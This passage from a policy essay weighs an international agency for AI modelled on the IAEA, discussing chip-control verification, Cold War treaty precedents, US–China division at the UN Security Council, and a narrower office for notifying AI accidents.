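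Critics reply that controlling chips does not give control over finished models. Unlike a reactor, a trained model with a trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken the plan by reducing the need for huge data centres. Other critics in Hatz's review doubt that an international agency could keep up with the technology, or that governments agree enough about the danger to create one. Baker is more optimistic and thinks verification could become manageable if it focuses on hardware and governments develop the methods early.

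The IAEA is a mixed example because it can inspect and report but has to leave punishment to the Security Council and its members, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Governing dual-use technologies*. They also describe the biological weapons treaty, which relied on states' own declarations instead of inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the treaty until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed system of checks, partly to protect companies' confidential information. American AI companies could raise the same objection.

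Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China would see a chip agreement that grew out of American export controls in much the same way. Belfield's separate proposal for a joint AI project between the United States and its allies leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. The World Internet Conference report proposes a system centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls and zero-sum thinking for leaving less room for cooperation. Advocates on both sides can therefore support an international body while disagreeing about who should run it. Röhrlich observes that governments have always used technology regulation partly to claim leadership.

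Official statements at the Security Council showed the same division. Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, opposed any move towards global governance and, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international solidarity and equal attention to development and safety. Russia's delegate accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to make its own decisions about it. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left mostly to the market.

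Much of this debate concerns safeguards. The 1986 conventions gave the IAEA simpler tasks that require no inspectors, such as forwarding notifications and finding experts. An office that did the same for AI accidents would not have to count chips or see inside a model, so the technical objections to an IAEA for AI hardly apply to it. Both governments would still have to accept the office.

Such an office also has good reason to stay out of arms control. As Wasil and colleagues recount, Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. The reviews of reactor safety continued during the war. If one body handled both AI accidents and chip controls, a failure on chip controls, the harder task, would put the work on accidents at risk.

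The UN's scientific panel on AI could become part of such an office. It published an account of the July incident as the General Assembly opened, much as INSAG explained Chernobyl in 1986. But INSAG belonged to an agency that rivals had run together for almost thirty years, and the governments that read its report were about to sign a convention requiring them to notify other countries of nuclear accidents. Bengio's panel can explain an AI accident after a company admits to it, but he was still asking the Security Council for a system for reporting such accidents.
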